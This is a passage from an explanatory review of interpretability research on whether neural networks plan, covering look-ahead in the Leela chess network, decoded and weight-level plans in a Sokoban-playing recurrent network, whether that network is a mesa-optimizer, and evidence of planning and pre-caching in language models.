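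The seventh move, the player's fourth turn, seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and probes for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles of this length and had to relax the difficulty requirements to get that many.

Probes could also predict the opponent's moves from the activations, although patching the landing squares of those moves had no strong effect by itself. The opponent's fourth move was harder to predict than the player's fifth, which is odd because a program that played out the line in order would have to settle the fourth move before choosing the fifth. The network may not work through the line in order, or it may represent the opponent's moves in a form that the probe decodes poorly.

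### Look-ahead or patterns?

In the discussion under Jenner's post, a commenter argued that Leela may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. In the knight puzzle, the network could learn from training that moving the knight to g6 is often right when the king is on h8, White controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would have the same effect.

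Jenner replied that simple patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuum. A network might learn the pattern for exactly these squares, for the mirror image as well, for any capture on g6, or for rook mates in general. He put Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to attention heads that seem to do the same thing in many positions.

The commenter thought the important difference between looking ahead and relying on a pattern was how the network would handle a combination it had never seen. If no training game had contained the bishop's defence on h6, a network that plays through the line could still find it, but one that relies on the pattern would probably miss it. The commenter suggested training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one type of mate left out of the examples for the second task. A network that looks ahead should still be able to predict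 that type by following its own good moves to the mate. Jenner thought the network would probably generalise to a narrow type of mate in any case, because the two tasks would share most of the network, so even this experiment might be hard to interpret.

In September 2024, the same critic published a test of the unmodified Leela network. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates the probabilities of winning, drawing and losing. If it chooses the first move of a forced mate because it has found the mate, it should also estimate a high probability of winning.

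The critic collected 193,704 problems from a German association for chess composition. Composed problems don't resemble ordinary games, so memorised patterns should help less. The critic removed problems with invented rules, checked the solutions with a conventional chess engine, and kept 1,895 problems in which only one move wins. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten turns.

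Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but the other results didn't look like calculation. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even where Leela had chosen the winning move. The critic concluded that calculation might contribute occasionally but can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles.

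Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela might often choose the right first move because the move looked natural, without representing why it won. His own study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles where the weak network found the move. The critic had considered the same kind of filter but worried that it would select puzzles that networks are bad at.

If Leela's estimate were 95% whenever it had found the mate and 30% whenever it had guessed, it would need to find the mate in only about 15% of the solved problems to average 40%. Even 15% may be too high, because the critic saw little difference between the distributions of estimates for solved and unsolved problems.

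Failure on a mate in eight is no evidence against look-ahead over three moves. A mate in *n* turns takes 2*n* − 1 moves as Jenner and colleagues count them, so even a mate in four reaches the seventh move, where Cruz found only weak traces of look-ahead. The failures on short mates are harder to reconcile with general look-ahead, since a general procedure that reliably looked three moves ahead should recognise a mate in two even in an artificial position.

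The critic's results therefore don't contradict the finding of Jenner and colleagues, which concerns the causal role of future moves in a narrow set of puzzles. They count against the stronger claim that a general search produces much of Leela's strength, but Jenner did not defend that claim. He thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

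The objection that the network only matches patterns is harder to dismiss. A network that stores a three-move pattern, including where the rook will go, could count as looking ahead, as the stored route in the maze did. The shared heads make it less plausible that the network stores thousands of unrelated patterns, but they don't show that it could find an unfamiliar defence. Cruz also says his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

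### When the network drops the right move

Later work suggests another reason why look-ahead and success do not always occur together. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move ranked highest after each layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

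The earlier experiments gave similar results on unsolved puzzles. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, the single weight in L12H12 still mattered, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. So information about the winning line was present and still raised the probability of the right move, but other influences outweighed it.

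Those influences seem to favour safety. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues calculated a direction from ordinary positions and shifted a late layer's activations along it to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

They take this as causal evidence that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. It is good evidence that such a preference affects the choice of move, but with the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general test set that it had never solved at any layer. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from making sacrifices more attractive in general, which helps in puzzles whether or not the network had already found the answer.

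The study also bears on the dispute over winning probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move it had preferred. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move, even though it had chosen the other move in a single pass from the original position. Jenner and colleagues similarly note that the network plays better when a program tries every legal move and compares the network's estimates of the resulting positions. The program should add little if one forward pass already made that comparison fully.

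### Several moves at once

Another commenter on Jenner's post suggested checking whether the network considers several moves in parallel, since networks often have spare computation within a layer. Cruz tested this in puzzles with two plausible lines. For a puzzle to qualify, Leela had to give each of the two first moves at least 30% probability, and the replies and follow-ups in both lines had to be fairly certain and land on suitably different squares. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles qualified.

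With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the landing square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and the same happened with A and B swapped. So the network seems to represent a follow-up to each of two first moves, not just look ahead along a single line.

It is less clear whether the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have 45% and the other moves share 10%. If patching reduces B's score by 1 before the network converts scores to probabilities, A rises to 63% even though its own score hasn't changed. Cruz's result would therefore follow if the network scored each first move separately, based partly on its follow-up, and then chose the move with the highest score.

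That might still count as a simple comparison. In the maze, raising the score of one square made A* choose the other route, and Cruz's experiment comes closer to that test than any of the experiments on a single line. But the score in A* is known to measure the length of a route. Nobody has shown that the information on B's square measures how well line B turns out, and it may only indicate that B matches a familiar pattern. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each.

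Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, compared candidate moves in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features, such as "an opposing rook defends this square", and removed them one at a time. For each of the two most likely moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. They measured the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of features on both by the number on at least one.

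| Positions | Overlap between the two lists |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| The network clearly prefers one move | 1.63% |
| The two moves have similar probabilities | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7% means that about 13 of the 100 features appear on both lists. Features for one move also had much stronger effects on each other than on features for the rival move. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning and point out that it fits the network's design, which calculates each move's score from that move's starting and landing squares. A collection of separate heuristics could show the same separation, so low overlap is evidence that the network processes several moves at once, but not that it searches the lines that follow them.

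In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend that square. They copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, as if the pawn were defended. The probability of the queen move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as it should if the network considers Black's possible reply.

Even without this interference, the network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than the immediate mate. Removing the feature for White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating queen move to 90.6%. A search that checked the result of each legal move would have found the mate with or without that pawn.

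## Planning in a Sokoban network, from decoded plans to weights

The chess experiments did not show whether Leela compares one line of play with another. Researchers have learned more about how the DRC plans. This is the Sokoban network from the section on behavioural tests, and it is easier to study because it is much smaller and its layout matches the board. Researchers first decoded its plans from its activations, then traced how its weights produce them.

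The network learned to push Sokoban's boxes onto their targets from reward alone, with no model of the game. It earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points for every move.

Most of these experiments use DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

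### What the network represents on each square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) on 250 million moves and guessed that it would plan square by square. They defined two concepts for every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose a box is two squares to the left of its target, and the player pushes it right twice. The box concept is "right" for the box's square and the square next to it, and "never" for the target. After the first push, the box's old square also becomes "never", unless another box will cross it later. Because the labels describe only the future, the experimenters had to wait until the agent had finished a level to fill them in.

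For each concept, they trained a linear probe to read the 32 numbers at one square and choose among the five answers. Such a probe has only 160 weights. They also trained a larger probe that reads a 3 × 3 patch, and gave probes of both sizes the board itself instead of the network's activations. Since most squares are "never", they used the macro F1 score, which averages the scores for the five answers so that the rare ones count equally. The second layer gave these results:

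| Concept | One square, network | One square, board only | 3 × 3 patch, network | 3 × 3 patch, board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next arrival | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square probe of the board could hardly do well, because knowing that a square is empty floor is very little help in predicting whether a box will cross it. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved this probe a lot, but improved the probe of the network much less. This suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square's own position.

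This gap, like the one between Leela and a random network, makes it unlikely that the probe computes the answer itself, but it doesn't show how the network computes it. After a few ticks, the activations at one square already combine information from much of the board, and a good set of heuristics could use that information to predict many pushes.

### How a plan takes shape

Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of arrows. The arrows mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes one is missing or wrong. The boxes' routes contain fewer mistakes than the player's, and Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and adds the player's walking where needed.

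Decoding the map after every tick shows some parts of the routes growing forwards from a box and others growing backwards from a target until they meet. This looks like bidirectional search, a standard method that saves time by searching from both ends. Several routes can grow during the same tick.

The maps also change in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the first map shows a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. That push would leave the player blocking the corridor and unable to reach another box. A few ticks later, the map shows a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially have routes to the same target, although one of the boxes can't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the other box has a route to a different target.

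Levels unlike those in training provide some of the most informative examples. When the experimenters removed the player from the board, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although in some cases the plan later vanished. The routes therefore can't just be a forecast of where the player will move from its present position. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network sometimes treats a route as complete and stops looking for a better one.

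These are hand-picked examples from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. They show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

A more systematic test used 1,000 ordinary levels. The experimenters made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and compared the decoded plan after each tick with what the agent later did. The plan's F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in every layer. This score measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. But extra time helps the agent solve more levels, so at least some of the changes are probably improvements.

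Bush and colleagues then built levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target cuts off another box and target at the far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps. It needed two extra steps to reach that rate when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded route grew back from the far end, and the planned first push changed once the route reached the mouth. This looks much more like an agent using the result of a search than the general benefit from thinking time does, because the delay depends on how far the route has to grow.

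### Making the agent take the long way

Bush and colleagues ran almost exactly the experiment suggested earlier for the small maze, using a probe's vector to turn the agent away from a route. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the player or the box had passed it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

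| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The experimenters wrote in only the first arrow of the long route, and in the published examples the decoded map shows that the network filled in the rest. If the probe had found only a by-product of the decision, adding its vectors shouldn't have produced a new, complete route.

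The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the player's route, and the results varied between sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it, and the long route is the only alternative. The box result in the last layer is more convincing in this respect, because random vectors almost never worked there.

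An edit can also improve the agent's play. Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap. Adding a single arrow that sent the player into the corridor let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Adding this arrow in the second layer also led the network to change its plan for the box and push it out of the way. The same layer hardly responded to an arrow for the box itself. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network checks for conflicts between the player's route and the boxes' routes at or just after the second layer.

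Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a later version of the study that described the agent's loops, criticised these tests for using simple handmade levels. They edited a different DRC(3,3) on standard levels from the hard set. Adding the same vector everywhere can push too little in one place and too much in another, so they instead raised the score for the chosen direction to a fixed level α:

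*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the probe's vector for that direction. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

A box went in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures seemed to involve pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target was elsewhere. A more generous measure therefore counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a mistake. The success rate by this measure was 82.5%. The corresponding figures for the player's direction were 7.1% and 20.7%.

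When the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan. So the plan in the activations affects the next move, but the network keeps rebuilding it from the board.

### Plans and thinking time in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. They trained new probes on each copy to measure how well-formed its representations were, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent could solve with five steps of thinking time. Copies with poorly formed representations gained little from the thinking time, and the gain grew as the representations improved.

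This is only modest evidence that the plans cause the gain, because almost everything about a network improves early in training. For a more specific comparison, the researchers also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth extra tick. The copies that could improve their plans also solved more levels with extra time. We should expect this if the network spends the time working on its plan, though it is still a correlation.

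### Reading the plan without a probe

The probes showed what the network represents, but not how it computes it. For that, Taufeeque and colleagues returned in 2025 to the network from the 2024 study and inspected all of its 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Many turned out to be readable directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that if a box is there, the player will push it right. (In some channels, the strong values are negative.)

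| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Player movement | future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | future movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | the move the player is about to make | 8 |
| Objects | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
| Unlabelled | no clear pattern | 21 |

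The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some represent movement within about ten steps, and others represent movement 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the player has made the first, and then a short-term channel represents it.

The network has to turn the plan into a single move for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand above it, so one player channel copies a box channel, shifted up by one square. Other weights fill in the player's moves between pushes. The next-action channels then pick out the direction at the player's current square and spread it across the whole board, where the final part of the network reads it.

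To test whether the network relies on the path channels, the researchers erased only those channels' memory of the previous step, using the ablation described in the first section. The share of medium levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are 59 path channels, so the larger drop could be due to their number alone. To check this, the researchers applied the ablation to random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the 37 other channels.

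The network could still solve many levels without this memory, presumably because nine layers of computation before each move are enough to rebuild a short plan. The 10.5% drop shows that the other channels also carry useful information from one move to the next, and more than half of those channels have no label.

### How the weights extend and prune a path

We can read the plan from the network's channels, and the weights between channels show how the plan forms. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the first filters to process the board start plan fragments by activating path channels at squares next to boxes, targets and the player. Other filters, which they call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments.

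Take a row of six squares with a box on the first and its target on the sixth. The plan needs a "right" activation on squares 1 to 5. In an idealised version, the process goes as follows:

| Stage | Squares with "right" active |
|---|---|
| The board filters start both ends | 1 and 5 |
| The kernels extend once | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| The kernels extend again | 1 to 5 |

The forward kernel copies "right" from one square to the next square to the right. This is useful only because pushing a box right moves it there, so the weights contain part of a transition model, the learned counterpart of the maze's transition function. The backward kernel uses the same fact in reverse. Separate kernels let a path turn, for instance from "right" to "down". These are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to extend a path in a straight line and turn only when the path can't continue straight.

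Filters that detect walls, targets and boxes keep the path from running past the target or through a wall by adding negative values there, which cancel the extension. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by a constant lets the network solve some boards much larger than those in training, which also supports this account of what the kernels do.

The same extension kernels can also remove a path. In one level, a path growing back from a target reaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. The straight kernel is stronger, so the path goes straight on, later turns, and runs into a wall. The wall produces a strong negative value, which the extension kernels carry back along the path as they would a positive one. The path weakens all the way to the junction, and the other branch then grows and meets the path from the box.

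The researchers tested this by making the negative values at the wall positive. The network then extended the branch straight through the wall. They also looked through 512 levels for places where part of a plan had lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They point out that negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as helping the network choose between directions.

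The result resembles the moment in the maze when A* dropped the route through C1. But A* returns to an alternative kept on a list with a score, and the account of the Sokoban network contains no such list. In the network, an alternative comes back because the kernels can grow it again once the stronger path stops suppressing it.

### One box with two equal routes

The clearest evidence that the network compares plans comes from a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the activations tick by tick.

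By the second tick, fragments of both routes are present. "Down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square, and parts of both routes are also extending backward from the target. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the fragments and the turning kernels bend them towards each other.

Meanwhile, the two directions compete, because on any given square each short-term channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and that at each tick the stronger channel rises and the weaker one falls by the difference between them. That difference then triples at each tick, so even a tiny initial lead soon becomes large.

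| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.04 | −0.04 |

The difference triples each time, and after three ticks only "down" is left. The researchers call the real process a winner-takes-all mechanism, and in their example it settles the direction on the box's square by the sixth tick. The extension kernels then spread the result along the rest of the route, and the box goes down first.

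"Down" wins because its channels happen to strengthen themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, not because the route is better. To check that the competition causes the choice, the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active.

This is a stronger result than Cruz obtained for Leela. In the Sokoban network, two routes for the same box are active at once, identifiable weights make them suppress each other, and removing those weights stops the selection. In Leela, lowering the score of one first move would have raised the probability of the other even if the network had scored them separately. The competition between routes may also explain why the Sokoban network sometimes ignored a newly opened shortcut, since a route that has already been selected suppresses any alternative that starts to grow.

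The competition also appears very early in training. The researchers compared the average weight connecting a direction to itself with the average weight connecting it to other directions:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

The result is +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second is negative. It rose from about −1 to +1 within the first 19 million moves, less than 1% of training. Because the measure ignores the size of the weights, this shows only that they had the right signs by then. Their sizes kept growing afterwards.

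### Channels against probes

If the channels carry the plan, editing them should change the agent's moves more reliably than editing along a probe's vector. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 moves, counting a success when they could make the agent take a different action they had chosen.

| What the experimenters edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, after spreading across the board | 99.7% |
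| Next-action channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Player probe | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% provide little evidence about planning, because the next-action channels come just before the output and hold only a single move. The comparison between the movement channels and the probes is more relevant, and from it the researchers conclude that earlier probes had found a representation that was predictive but not causal.

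They reason that a probe is trained only to predict well. Suppose one channel drives a push to the right and another tends to be active at the same time but doesn't affect the push. A probe can predict the push from either channel, and may well divide its weight between them. When an experimenter adds the probe's vector to the activations, part of the change then goes into the channel that has no effect. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the earlier probes put weight on such channels as well as on the path channels.

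The explanation is plausible, but "not causal" is too strong. The box probe succeeded 82.5% of the time, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the box channels. Bush and colleagues' vectors made their agent take entirely different routes. A probe can evidently find a direction that includes the causal channels along with others.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair. The two probe scores are identical to the best-case results that Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 for hard levels, while the 2025 study generally used medium ones. This mismatch is less likely to explain the large difference for the player's movements. The channels still succeeded only about half the time on those movements, partly because they affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included cases where the player was.

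Finding the channels also made it easier to identify the weights involved. A probe's vector mixes many channels, so it is hard to tell which weights produced it. Once the researchers knew that a particular channel represented "box right", they could look at the weights leading into it.

### How complete the account is

The idealised kernels in the researchers' explanation are averages. When they displayed the individual kernels that extend "down" paths, many, but fewer than half, had the expected pattern. They describe most of the others as the same pattern, either shifted or with an extra square or two. These irregularities would matter little if they cancelled out, but nobody has shown that a network with only the idealised kernels would play equally well.

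The labels for the channels are also approximate. A linear combination of the present board and the agent's future moves correlated 66% on average with the box channels' activations, compared with 21% for the board alone. Future moves account for much of what these channels do. The rest may include rejected plans, which don't appear in the agent's actual moves, or something that nobody has identified.

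Taufeeque and colleagues also report behaviour that they can't explain. The agent sometimes makes some of the pushes for one box, switches to a second, and then returns to the first to save steps. They don't explain how or when the network determines the switch. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

The first gap is important because finding a route for one box is a lot like solving the small maze, while Sokoban is harder because boxes block each other and the order of the pushes matters. Extra thinking time seemed to help the agent mainly by improving the order in which it pushed the boxes. The decoded maps show plans changing when two boxes conflict, but the analysis of the weights explains the routes much better than the order.

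The researchers repeated their analysis on four other networks with the same design but different random starting points. Using an automatic method for labelling channels, which agreed fairly well with their labels for the first network (an F1 score of 0.74), they found similar numbers of path channels in all of them. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. This makes it unlikely that the first network was a fluke, but the check again relied on averaged kernels.

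Evidence for the decoded plans comes from two separately trained networks and two sets of probes, though the research groups weren't fully independent, since Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also report signs of plans in a ResNet, so a plan that affects behaviour doesn't seem to require recurrence. The weight-level analysis covered only the DRC, so it doesn't show whether a ResNet builds its plans with anything like extension kernels.

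### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a mesa-optimizer when they introduced the term in 2019. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network is one, and that it shows agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They set aside transformers that carry out a step of gradient descent, because those networks don't act in an environment.

They list four things that a search algorithm needs, and their findings suggest roughly this correspondence with A*:

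| Part of a search | A* in the maze | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | squares on its list | positions in the path channels |
| Transition model | the function that gives the next square | extension kernels and negative values at obstacles |
| Rule for what to explore | lowest score first | straight on before turning |
| Value for choosing a plan | number of moves | strength of activation |

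The last row is the most doubtful. The researchers compare activation strength to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given state. Positive values spread back along a path from targets, and negative values spread back from obstacles, so strength reflects whether a route seems to work. But strength doesn't fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per move. Any preference for short routes comes from the way the paths grow. When directions tie, the network picks the one with stronger weights.

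In a 2024 study of the same network, with several of the same authors, Taufeeque and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. They said, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had failed to train a probe for the value of a plan and had found no sign of simultaneous plans. The winner-takes-all mechanism is evidence of simultaneous plans, because two routes do coexist and compete. It only partly resolves the question of value. The weights compare the strengths of path fragments on one square, but nobody has found an estimate in the network of how well each complete plan would turn out.

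Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the original definition, which requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The network does search in the sense used here, since it considers alternative routes and uses an evaluation of them to choose one. The closest thing it has to an explicit objective is the set of target positions, together with weights that start paths at targets and stop them at walls. It is reasonable to call the network a mesa-optimizer if this counts as an objective, but if an objective must be a separate function that scores finished plans, the evidence for search is stronger than the evidence for an objective.

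The network is much less plausible as an example of general-purpose search. It can handle new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, but the task is always to push boxes onto targets. Its kernels encode how a box moves on a grid, and its two-ended search works because the board shows both ends of every route. In a problem without visible targets, the backward kernels would have nowhere to start. Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as specific to this domain and especially well suited to it.

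## Planning inside language models

The Sokoban network's plans were routes across a board, and the network had activations for every square. A language model can write about anything, so it is much harder to guess what a plan would look like or where in the model it would be. A search could take place within one forward pass, across the hidden states of successive tokens, or in written reasoning.

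To search within one forward pass, a language model would have to generate candidates for the next token or later ones, score them in some way and discard some, all between the first layer and the last. A detector would have to find these steps in the activations at one position in the text.

A search could also extend over several tokens. A transformer keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and its attention heads read them while it processes later ones. A plan formed at the end of one line of a poem could therefore guide every word of the next. Stored activations give the model more memory but no additional serial steps, because layer 20 can read what layer 19 produced for earlier tokens but not what layer 30 produced. Only the token the model writes goes back to the first layer. To detect a plan, researchers would look for activations at one position that represent a word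 the model writes later, and test whether changing them changes the text that follows.

In written reasoning, a model writes out options and evaluates them, then answers with that text in its context. An experimenter can read these options without a probe and edit them directly. However, the text may not match the computation that produces the answer.

### A rhyme ready before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

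A model could improvise this line, starting with something about hunger and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to work this way.

To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word or sound. They then worked out which features had strengthened which others on this prompt. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

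This analysis describes an imitation of the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. The edit worked at the line break but had no effect at the other tokens they tried.

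The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features strengthened features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model used a construction that suited "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. The edit thus often controls the ending, but this result doesn't show whether the model built a sensible line around the word. In one published success, a poem about a bot continues "who tried to be helpful and green". In another, adding "rabbit" led to a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

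The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or their method may have missed the features. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model uses information from the line break at the right moment.

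### Preparing for later words without planning

Finding information about a later word in a model's activations doesn't show that the model prepared for that word. Suppose a model is reading a cake recipe. Representing "cake" helps it predict that the next word is "flour", and the same representation will help it predict "oven" ten words later. A probe could then find information about "oven" even though the model had computed only what it needed for "flour".

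*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why a model's hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features the model computes to predict the present token also happen to be useful for later ones. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something that is useless for the present token because it will be useful later.

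Training can reward pre-caching even though it scores each output only on the next token. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, and ℓⱼ the prediction error at position *j*. Gradient descent uses the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at the current position, while those with *j* > *i* change the computation at one position to improve a later prediction, which is called pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the *j* > *i* terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to improve later predictions. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching must be useful.

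They first built a task in which it plainly is. At each position, the network receives a random number xₙ. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but with probability p it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A two-layer transformer can easily sum sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it computes and stores sin(10xₙ) as soon as it sees xₙ. Otherwise it has to compute ten sines at once. When each position had a probability p = 0.3 of needing the sum, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes found the sine for the current number after the first layer, as pre-caching predicts. They found it even with p = 0.01, when there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

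Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The normally trained version had a prediction error of 3.28, and the myopic version had an error of 3.40. A version that could not read earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in error that came from reading earlier tokens ((5.33 − 3.40)/(5.33 − 3.28)).

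Wu and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the next token from the ordinary model's past activations and doesn't have to prepare anything for later tokens. Its error was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. Breadcrumbs appear to explain most of what small models carry forward.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found a noticeable difference at the top of that range. These models are all very small by current standards, so we can't infer from this experiment how much pre-caching a frontier model does.

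Even clear pre-caching is far from search. The network that stores a sine has computed a value for later use, but it hasn't selected or even represented any future output.

### Writing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if it represents a later word or concept, and that representation causes it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Decoding a later token is not enough to show this. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that task needs no plan.

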